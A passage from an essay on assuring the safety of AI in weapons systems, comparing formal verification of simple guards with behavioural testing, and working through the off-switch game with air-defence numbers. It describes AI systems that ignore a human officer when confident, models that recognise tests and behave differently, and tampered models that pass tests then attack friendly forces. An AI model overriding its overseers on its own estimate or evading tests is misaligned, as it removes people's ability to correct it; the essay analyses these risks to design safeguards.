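Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such a proof is about a model of the world, not the world itself. He doubts that anyone could model the most serious threats, or measure the current state of the world, accurately enough for the proof to apply. The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado illustrates his point. Engineers might have proved that the battery would never fire on an aircraft that sent a friendly identification signal. Even a flawless proof would not have saved the Tornado's crew, because the battery received no signal from their aircraft.

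Dalrymple and colleagues expect some uncertainty in the world model and would represent it explicitly. A model could allow for friendly aircraft whose identification signals have failed, and the verifier would then have to prove the system safe for them too. This works well for uncertainty that the designers know about. But if any silent aircraft might be friendly, a battery whose specification allowed no chance of killing a friendly pilot could never fire on one, even if it were an enemy bomber. The designers would have to accept some chance and estimate it from data, and the guarantee would be no better than that estimate. The model would also still omit any uncertainty that nobody had thought of.

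Proofs have worked well for small pieces of software. In a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, engineers rebuilt part of the software of Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter, and proved properties of the most important parts. In 2015 professional hackers started with access to one part of the helicopter's computer system and could not break into the rest. But such proofs depend on the hardware. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in common processors that let one program steal another's secrets by timing the processor's operations. Software that was correct under a model of the processor that left out those timings could still leak data.

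Formal proof is much better suited to the guard than to the AI or the battlefield, because the guard can be a short program with a few simple rules, which engineers can describe exactly. This also means the guard can only prevent harms that somebody has managed to express as a simple rule.

### Goals that give a reason to accept correction

Limits and guards can contain a system whose goals are bad. The most demanding kind of benign design gives the system goals that make it accept correction willingly, so that it does not look for gaps in those limits and guards. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues analysed one version in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a person decides whether to stop it. The robot aims to do what the person wants but is unsure what that is.

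Consider an air-defence system that has detected an aircraft it cannot identify. It estimates a 90 per cent chance that firing is right, which would be worth +10, and a 10 per cent chance that the aircraft is friendly, in which case firing would be worth −40. Holding fire is worth 0. If the system acts alone, firing is worth on average

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−40) = 5.

An officer who never makes a mistake would allow every good shot and stop every bad one, so deferring to her would be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 points. The system gains 4 points by leaving its off switch with her, even though nobody has ordered it to obey, because it is unsure whether a shot is good and she knows.

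A real officer makes mistakes. If she wrongly stops a good shot or wrongly allows a bad one at a rate e, deferring to her is worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.1 × (−40) × e = 9 − 13e.

This is more than 5 only when e is below 4/13, or about 31 per cent. If the officer is less reliable than that, the system would do better, by its own estimate, to ignore her.

Time pressure affects this calculation because an officer who has to hurry makes more mistakes, while one who takes her time may let the target get away or hit something first. The invented figures below assume that a missed shot is worth 0, the same as holding fire.

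| Officer's time to decide | Her error rate | Chance that the shot is still possible | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 35% | 100% | 4.5 |
| 20 seconds | 15% | 90% | 6.3 |
| 60 seconds | 5% | 50% | 4.2 |

Acting alone is worth 5, so the system has a reason to defer only to the officer who takes 20 seconds. With a faster missile, deferring might be worth less than acting alone however quickly the officer decides. Anyone who relies on this incentive needs to know how often officers make mistakes in real conditions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* recommends testing nuclear AI tools with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. An error rate measured with rested officers in a quiet room would make deference look more secure than it is.

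If the system's estimates are right, the people it protects are also better off when it ignores an officer who is wrong more than 31 per cent of the time. That is the argument for letting machines fire at fast missiles by themselves. The danger is that the estimates are wrong. Suppose an overconfident system puts the chance that the aircraft is friendly at 1 per cent when it is really 10 per cent. It calculates that acting alone is worth 9.5 points and that deferring to an officer who errs 10 per cent of the time is worth about 8.9, so it acts alone. Acting alone is really worth 5 points, while deferring would have been worth 7.7.

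In this game, a system has the least reason to allow a shutdown when it is mistakenly confident, which is also when an off switch is most needed. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) makes a related criticism, showing that a system of this kind can lose its reason to obey a shutdown if designers misdescribe what people might want. Designers could force the system to wait, but the protection would then come from that constraint and not from the system's goals.

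The game also assumes that designers can choose the system's goal and its uncertainty precisely. A language model's goals result from training on a great deal of text and feedback, and no engineer writes them down. Developers instead train the model's character by rewarding behaviour that fits a written description of the values they want it to have.

Character training is part of how engineers build a system, so it is design in the ordinary sense. Like training on human writing, it gives some reason to expect good behaviour. But no theory predicts how reliably a given amount of training will produce a given character, so developers find out mainly by testing. For example, the evidence that OpenAI's training reduced o3's covert actions came from evaluations that o3 sometimes recognised as tests.

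A method that relies on tests can still be trustworthy. For centuries, smiths hardened steel by heating and cooling it before anyone could explain why this worked. People reasonably trusted the swords and springs made that way, because steel behaves the same in a test as in use and blades from the same forge are much alike. Tests are weaker evidence for a language model, which may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, and which may also differ from other models trained in the same way.

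Assurance that a trained character is benign should therefore be treated as resting on tests rather than design, at least for now. Research into models' internal workings could change this. If engineers could find the part of a model that makes it stop when ordered, and show that this part controls its decisions in war as well as in exercises, they would have a reason based on its design to expect it to stop. Current tools fall far short of this, though they can detect whether a model represents a situation as a test.

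### Both routes applied to one missile-defence battery

American policy already requires both kinds of evidence. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI* quotes a requirement for "rigorous hardware and software verification and validation" as well as realistic tests. A missile-defence battery that protects a base from ballistic missiles is a useful example for comparing the two.

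Suppose an AI chooses a launcher's targets, and a separate guard with its own radar disconnects the launcher unless the target is moving faster than 1,000 metres per second. Airliners fly at about 250 metres per second and no fighter in service reaches the limit, but many ballistic missiles exceed it. As in the earlier calculation, the AI has also handled 50,000 simulated alerts without a mistake.

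| | Benign by design: the guard's speed limit | Tested to be benign: the AI's 50,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| What it establishes | The battery cannot fire at anything slower than 1,000 metres per second, whatever the AI does | With 95 per cent confidence, the AI makes no more than 6 mistakes per 100,000 alerts like those in the trials |
| What it assumes | The guard measures speed correctly, and the AI cannot reach the launcher another way | The trials resemble war, and the AI behaves the same way in both |
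| What it leaves open | Wrong shots at fast objects, and falling debris | New situations, weaknesses that an enemy finds, and behaviour that appears only outside tests |

The speed limit protects an airliner's passengers much better than the trials do. It works even in situations nobody imagined, as long as the airliner flies at an airliner's speed. It would work even if the AI were one of the tampered models IAPS warns of, which pass their tests and then attack friendly forces. It also still works after the AI is updated, because the guard stays the same.

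The speed limit cannot distinguish between two fast objects. If an ally launches a rocket nearby, the guard will let the battery fire at it, and only the AI's record gives reason to expect the AI to recognise the rocket as friendly. The trials are also the only evidence that the battery will hit anything. A battery that could not fire would satisfy the speed limit, so a design can guarantee no unauthorised harm without guaranteeing a useful weapon.

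Test results become gradually less informative as the war departs from the trials, whereas a design guarantee can hold completely and then fail all at once when one of its assumptions is false. Some radars, for example, can mistake a slow object for a fast one because of how they time their pulses. A proof that assumed the radar's reading was correct would not cover this error, and the guard would let the battery fire at an airliner with no warning that anything was wrong. Flying real aircraft past the radar might expose the fault.

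Testing is therefore most useful for checking the assumptions behind a design. The guard makes a simple decision in a fraction of a second, so engineers could test it on millions of recorded radar tracks. Those trials would provide much better evidence about the guard than the same number would about the AI, because the guard cannot distinguish an exercise from a war and has no goals to conceal. The tracks would still need to resemble a real battle, with jamming and damaged equipment.

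The speed limit makes the battery less useful because it prevents the battery from shooting down cruise missiles and most attack drones, which fly at airliner speeds or slower. In 2003 the limit would have kept Patriot from firing at the Tornado, which it mistook for a radar-homing missile, but it would also have kept Patriot from firing at many real missiles of that kind. A commander who has other weapons with different limits can use them against slower targets.

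If he does not, and cruise missiles are approaching, he will want to lower the limit to 200 metres per second, which would again allow the battery to fire at airliners. Under a scheme like Wang and colleagues', he could not change the limit alone, because the guard would accept a new rule only if it had a valid signature. If two officers at different headquarters had to sign it, one frightened commander could not remove the protection. But the officers might need ten minutes to check whether the airspace was clear, and a cruise missile 60 kilometres away would arrive in four minutes.
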